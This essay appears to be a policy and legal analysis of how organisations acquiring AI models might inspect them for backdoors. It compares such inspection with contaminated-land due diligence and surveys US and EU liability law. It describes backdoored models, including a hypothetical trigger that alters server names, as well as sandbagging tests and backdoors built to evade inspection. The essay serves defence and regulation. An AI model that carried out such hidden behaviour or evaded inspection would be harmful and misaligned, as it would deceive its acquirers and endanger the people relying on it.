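Whether testing can replace a ban depends partly on how much riskier the banned models are before testing. Suppose 1 in 100 models from one country has a backdoor and 1 in 1,000 from another. An inspection that catches half the backdoors and raises no false alarms lowers the first figure to about 1 in 200, which is still five times the risk of an uninspected model from the second country. The inspection would have to catch about 90% of backdoors to make the risks equal. If both countries start at 1 in 1,000, an inspected model from either is safer than an uninspected one from the other. Nobody has data on the real rates, so people who disagree about bans may be starting from different guesses.

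The possible damage matters too. A water company that lets a model operate its pumps has good reason to exclude a supplier it cannot trust, even if the chance of a backdoor is tiny. A company that uses the same model to sort restaurant reviews, on a computer with no other access, risks very little. The chairmen's limits on critical infrastructure reflect this difference, but their ban for federal systems would cover even trivial uses unless an agency got a waiver.

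Some proposals go further than the current order. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) promotes the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would keep all models from "foreign adversary" countries off federal computer systems. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

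Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration also discussed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No inspection could justify such a guarantee, so a company that gave one would in effect be insuring its customers against whatever the inspection had missed, and would have to decide what price made that worthwhile.

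## What a reasonable inspection would include and what it should earn

A buyer who has land inspected before the purchase gets information and, if the inquiry meets the legal standard, some protection from liability. Inspecting a model gives its acquirer only information. Before asking whether the law should offer acquirers similar protection, it helps to know how closely a model resembles land.

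### How far the comparison holds

In both cases, the seller usually knows more than the buyer but may not know about the hazard, so an inspector has to do more than ask questions.

Land inspections begin with records because drilling costs more. That order mostly works for models too, since a supplier can name its base model in a minute, whereas the inspectors in the UK sandbagging game spent about 48 hours on each model. But some tests are quicker than getting records. Bulut's comparison of outputs took only twelve runs, while a supplier might take weeks to agree to release its training records, so it makes sense to run a test like that at the start.

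The rules on missing information are the ones that best apply to AI models. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the inspector has to name the sources they consulted to fill each significant gap. If the gaps prevent the inspector from reaching a conclusion, the inspector must state that in the opinion. An inspector of models could write "The supplier told us it had deleted the fine-tuning examples, so we cannot say whether any were poisoned", which is more useful than "no backdoor found".

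The comparison with land is also weaker because thousands of organisations can run identical copies of a model. They can share the cost of one inspection, using a fingerprint to confirm that they have the same weights. If 1,000 organisations split a $100,000 inspection equally, each pays $100, but all 1,000 are exposed to any backdoor it misses. A customer whose contractor fine-tuned a model for that customer alone has no one to share the cost with.

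Unlike ASTM's standard for land, a standard for models should leave the exact prompts and tests unpublished, because attackers could design around them. It should still specify which hazards the inspector must look for and what the report must contain.

Removing a hazard from a model is also less certain than removing one from a property. The owner of the dry cleaner can install a fan and measure the vapour again, but Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain that a treated model is completely clean. A law that lets people knowingly acquire a hazard and manage it, as CERCLA does for some buyers, would therefore be harder to justify for models. But an acquirer can delete a suspicious model and use another, which a landowner can't do. The acquirer can also limit the damage. For example, the redirect is much less dangerous if a firewall lets the finished program contact only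 approved servers.

The largest difference is that CERCLA makes owners of contaminated land liable, while no general law does the same for owners of model weights. A company that stores a backdoored model and never runs it will probably not be liable to anyone, so it doesn't need a defence.

### A two-stage inspection

The inspection below is a proposal. No law or standard requires it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The first stage covers records, files and provenance, plus one quick test:

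1. Record the fingerprint of every file and check the supplier's signature. Prefer safetensors files, and read any code that comes with the model before running it.
2. List the base model, each later round of training, and who carried it out. If the base model is available, check that the weights are consistent with the supplier's account.
3. Find out where the training data came from, whether outsiders could add to it, whether other models wrote any of it, and whether it still exists.
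4. Ask the supplier for its test results, including failures, with dates and model versions. Get the answers signed.
5. Write down what the model will be able to read, change and send when it is in use.
6. Run the model and its base on a few ordinary tasks, on an isolated computer, and list what changed.

CERCLA also tells buyers to consider whether the price is suspiciously low. That is a poor clue here, because many good models are free.

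The second stage is the equivalent of drilling. It is warranted if the inspection has turned up a problem, such as weights that don't match the claimed base model, or a supplier who can't explain a change or refuses to answer a simple question. The intended use can also justify it. A model that will write code for products, act on customers' accounts or control machinery should go through the second stage even if the records look perfect, while one that sorts restaurant reviews on a computer with no other access usually doesn't need to.

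The inspector should choose among weight comparison, trigger search and capability tests based on the hazard that concerns them. They should also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the base model and report whether a colleague can find it.

Few acquirers have the staff for such an inspection. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. They also call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. For a small company, a shared certification body is probably the only realistic choice. Its fee should not depend on whether the deal goes through.

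Even with a good inspection, the buyer needs safeguards after the purchase. Reese and colleagues advise combining provenance checks with input and output filtering and continuous monitoring. These would be equivalent to the reasonable steps a landowner has to take after closing.

### Applying it to three kinds of acquisition

How much an inspector can do depends on how the acquirer gets the model.

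| Acquisition | Records stage | Sampling stage | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a whole company | Staff interviews, training data, internal tests | All methods, plus a search of the data | Training of a base model that someone else made |
| Receiving weights under a contract | Whatever the contract requires | All methods, if the base model is available | Withheld or deleted examples, and the base model's training |
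| Downloading weights without a contract | Public documents and other people's findings | The same methods, at the acquirer's own expense | Most of the training history |

The buyer of a company should search the training data before the seller destroys any infringing material. Someone who downloads a popular model should first look for an existing inspection of a file with the same fingerprint, then check when it was done and what it covered.

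The company with the Beech trial backdoor falls in the middle row. Suppose the contractor names the base model correctly but says it has deleted the fine-tuning examples. The inspector records the missing examples as a gap. The quick test then shows that the new version is more likely than the base model to write "invalid" in server names, a change nobody asked for. That finding justifies the second stage. The weight comparison shows the same replacement, but the trigger search fails.

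The report could then read: "The new version can replace .test with .invalid in server names. The brief does not cover this. We did not find the input that causes it." The company can refuse delivery, or pay for new fine-tuning on examples it can read, without knowing the trigger. If the contractor had delivered an adapter instead, the quick test would matter even more, because the weight comparison missed all of Bulut's backdoored adapters.

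The report should have an expiry date. A year seems reasonable for the records and the backdoor search. Capability tests should probably expire after six months, because people keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do. These periods are guesses, since nobody has measured how quickly such results go out of date. The whole report should expire at once if anyone changes the weights, and the acquirer should reopen it if the model gets access to new tools or data, or if someone publicly reports a problem with its base model.

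### What a report is worth

If 1 in 100 fine-tunes has a backdoor and an inspection performs as well as Bulut's main test, a flagged model has about a 28% chance of being backdoored, and a passed one about 0.15%. The clean result has divided the odds of a backdoor by

(1 − f) / (1 − d) ≈ 6.6,

where d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

But if the inspection catches only 10% of the backdoors a real adversary plants, a model that passes still has about a 0.92% chance of being backdoored, so the acquirer has learned almost nothing.

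The value in money depends on what is at stake. Let p be the share of models with backdoors, L the average loss from using a backdoored model, and C the cost of rejecting a delivery and finding a replacement. If the acquirer rejects every flagged model, the inspection is worth

pdL − (pd + (1 − p)f)C

before paying the inspector. The first part is the loss avoided, and the second is the cost of all the rejections, most of them mistaken. The table uses p = 1% and C = $100,000. In its middle row, half of the backdoors are like Bulut's and half are built to evade the inspection, which catches 10% of those.

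| Detection rate | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | Chance that a passed model is backdoored | Value if L is $2 million | Value if L is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 28% | 0.15% | $14,000 | $167,000 |
| 48% | 18% | 0.54% | $6,900 | $92,000 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.92% | –$270 | $18,000 |

At a detection rate of 10% and a loss of $2 million, the inspection is not worth doing even for free, because its false alarms cost more than the backdoors it catches would have. The acquirer could do better by running more tests on a flagged model instead of rejecting it immediately. If the loss would be $20 million, even this weak inspection is worth paying for.

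In the middle row, about 86% of the backdoored models that pass were built to evade the inspection. Paying a second firm to run the same search would therefore achieve little, though a different kind of search might do better.

This calculation depends on p, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 10,000 fine-tunes has a backdoor, even the 85% inspection loses money when $2 million is at stake. An inspection report can't supply p, but it can state which attacks the inspector's method has caught, how often, and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. An acquirer needs those figures to make the calculation.

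### What current law offers

American states have a few protections for companies that test their AI systems, but none resembles the innocent-purchaser defence. The closest is the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026. Under it, a defendant may not be found liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including attempts to attack its own system. The same protection applies if the company discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

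A buyer who finds contamination loses the innocent-purchaser defence, whereas in Texas a company earns protection by finding the problem. But that protection does little for someone who acquires a backdoored model. Most of the chapter's prohibitions require intent, for example to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, so an acquirer that did not know about the backdoor would rarely have broken them. Only the state can enforce the chapter, and it must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation.

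Colorado has moved away from rewarding good procedure. Under its 2024 AI act, companies using AI for important decisions about people had to take reasonable care, which they could show by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed a replacement in May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it drops both the duty of care and the affirmative defences, which are grounds for escaping liability.

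The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Colorado AI Act, states that complying with it is no defence to breaking other laws. In discrimination cases, courts must divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the system according to their relative fault. A contract cannot shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party, though insurance can still cover it. A careful inspection might lower an acquirer's share of the fault, but the bill does not guarantee this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

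The EU's AI Act places few duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company takes on a model provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means further training on roughly 5 trillion, far more than an ordinary fine-tune. Even then, the company must document only its own changes and new data. These guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

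The same Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models information about the models' limits and their training, testing and validation data. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt unless the model poses systemic risk under the Act, so someone who downloads a small open model may receive much less information.

EU product liability law is closer to CERCLA. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products first sold or used from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules.

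Suppose a company builds an acquired model into a home heating controller, and an attacker uses a backdoor to switch the heating off in winter. Someone who falls ill from the cold could claim compensation from the company without proving it was careless. The company could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, or limit it by contract. If the claimant could not explain the technical fault but showed that the product was likely to be defective, a court could presume that it was.

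But the directive covers much less than CERCLA. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to private property, and destroyed or corrupted personal files. If the redirect sent a customer's records to a stranger without altering them, the directive would probably not apply, although data protection law might. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who publishes a model, but not a company that sells a product containing it.

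Under the directive, a company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles CERCLA's reference to the ability to detect contamination, but the directive's test is objective and depends on what anyone could have discovered, so an acquirer that commissioned a good inspection could still be liable if a better method existed. Published research on detectors will probably make the defence harder to use for crude backdoors. The relevant period for judging that knowledge also continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates.

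A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it counts as its manufacturer, but it is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so its maker could argue that a backdoor in the base was somebody else's responsibility. A full fine-tune may change nearly every weight slightly, which makes it hard to say which part is unaffected. If the backdoor's trigger is known, the company could try it on the original model. Seeing the same behaviour there would be good evidence that the company did not introduce it.

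### The argument for and against a defence

The main argument for a defence is that it would give companies a reason to inspect, as fear of liability seems to have done for buyers of land. At present they may have a reason not to inspect, because under the EU directive a court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence. An inspection report that mentions an unexplained change could then help a claimant show that the product was defective, and a company could avoid creating that evidence by not inspecting.

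Opponents can reply that, while detectors are weak, a defence would protect companies that treat inspection as a formality. Suppose 1,000 companies acquire models, 10 of which have backdoors, and the standard inspection catches one of them. The other nine companies would have a certificate, and the people harmed by their models could claim only from an attacker they may never identify. The cases on land show that courts can end up arguing about missing declarations instead of what is in the ground.

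Supporters could answer that the defence need not depend on the inspection alone. Buyers of land can lose their protection after the purchase, as Ashley II did over its sumps. A defence for acquirers could also require them to restrict what the model can reach, monitor it, and replace it promptly if someone reports a problem. This is a good answer for a company that can isolate its model, but a weaker one if the model has to act on customers' accounts to be useful, since the same access would let a backdoor do harm.

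### Putting the duty on the supplier

A different view is that the supplier should do the inspecting. New Jersey has required this for certain industrial land since 1983. Under its *Industrial Site Recovery Act*, an owner who agrees to sell must notify the state within five days and investigate the site, starting with its history back to 1932. The sale generally cannot go ahead until the site has been declared clean or has a funded cleanup plan. An owner who wants to sell sooner can commit to the cleanup and set aside its estimated cost. The law also covers sales of shares that change who controls the business, so a buyer can't avoid it by acquiring the company instead of the land.

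If the seller fails to do this, *Grounds for voiding sale* (2023) in the New Jersey Revised Statutes lets the buyer cancel the sale and claim damages. The owner or operator is also liable for the cleanup regardless of fault. The legislature reasoned that a sale both reveals contamination and produces the money to deal with it.

Holding the supplier liable regardless of fault has advantages for AI models. The supplier has the training records and can test the model once for all its customers. Liability also gives it a reason to check its own data for examples that outsiders have poisoned.

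Connecticut also used the transfer of certain properties to trigger an investigation, with less encouraging results. McCarter & English's *Death Knell Inches Closer for Connecticut's Transfer Act* reports the criticism that the law discouraged some owners from selling and so left contamination in place. Almost 5,000 properties had entered the programme since the 1980s, and fewer than half had been cleaned up by 2025, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Applauds Legislative Approval of Release-Based Cleanup Regulations* (2025).

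The state ended the law on 1 March 2026, according to Connecticut DEEP's *DEEP and DECD Mark Implementation of New Release-Based Cleanup Program* (2026). The replacement does not require an investigation just because a property is changing hands. Nearly all other states work the same way, according to Schain's *Transfer Act sunset reshapes environmental risk in Connecticut real estate*.

Supporters of a seller's duty can fairly say that the figure of fewer than half proves little unless we know how many of those sites would have been cleaned up anyway. New Jersey has kept its law and made it more flexible, for example by letting licensed professionals certify some of the work. A model's supplier also has a simpler task than the owner of an old factory, because the supplier can often withdraw the model and train another.

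A dishonest supplier is a harder problem, because it will sign whatever declaration the law requires. The right to cancel the sale then helps only if somebody finds the backdoor. With a free download, there is no sale to cancel or payment to set aside, and the developer may be in a country where the acquirer's courts have no power. A supplier's duty would therefore work best for honest suppliers with something to lose, and most contractors are probably in this group.

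Milder versions already exist. The EU requires the documentation described above. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers of systems for important decisions to describe their training data "to the extent known" and to give notice of significant updates. An acquirer can get more by contract. The company in the Beech trial example could withhold $40,000 of a $200,000 fee for a year and reserve the right to return the model if anyone finds behaviour that the brief does not cover.

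A full defence for acquirers seems premature. Nobody knows what share of real backdoors an inspection would catch, and the people harmed by the ones it missed would bear the losses. It would be better to lower the fines for an acquirer that inspected the model, declared the gaps in its inspection and limited what the model could do, while anyone it harmed kept the right to compensation. The acquirer could then recover a share of that compensation from the supplier, based on their relative fault. If independent tests later show that a method reliably catches a particular hazard, even when the attacker knows the method, there would be a case for giving acquirers more protection from liability for that hazard.
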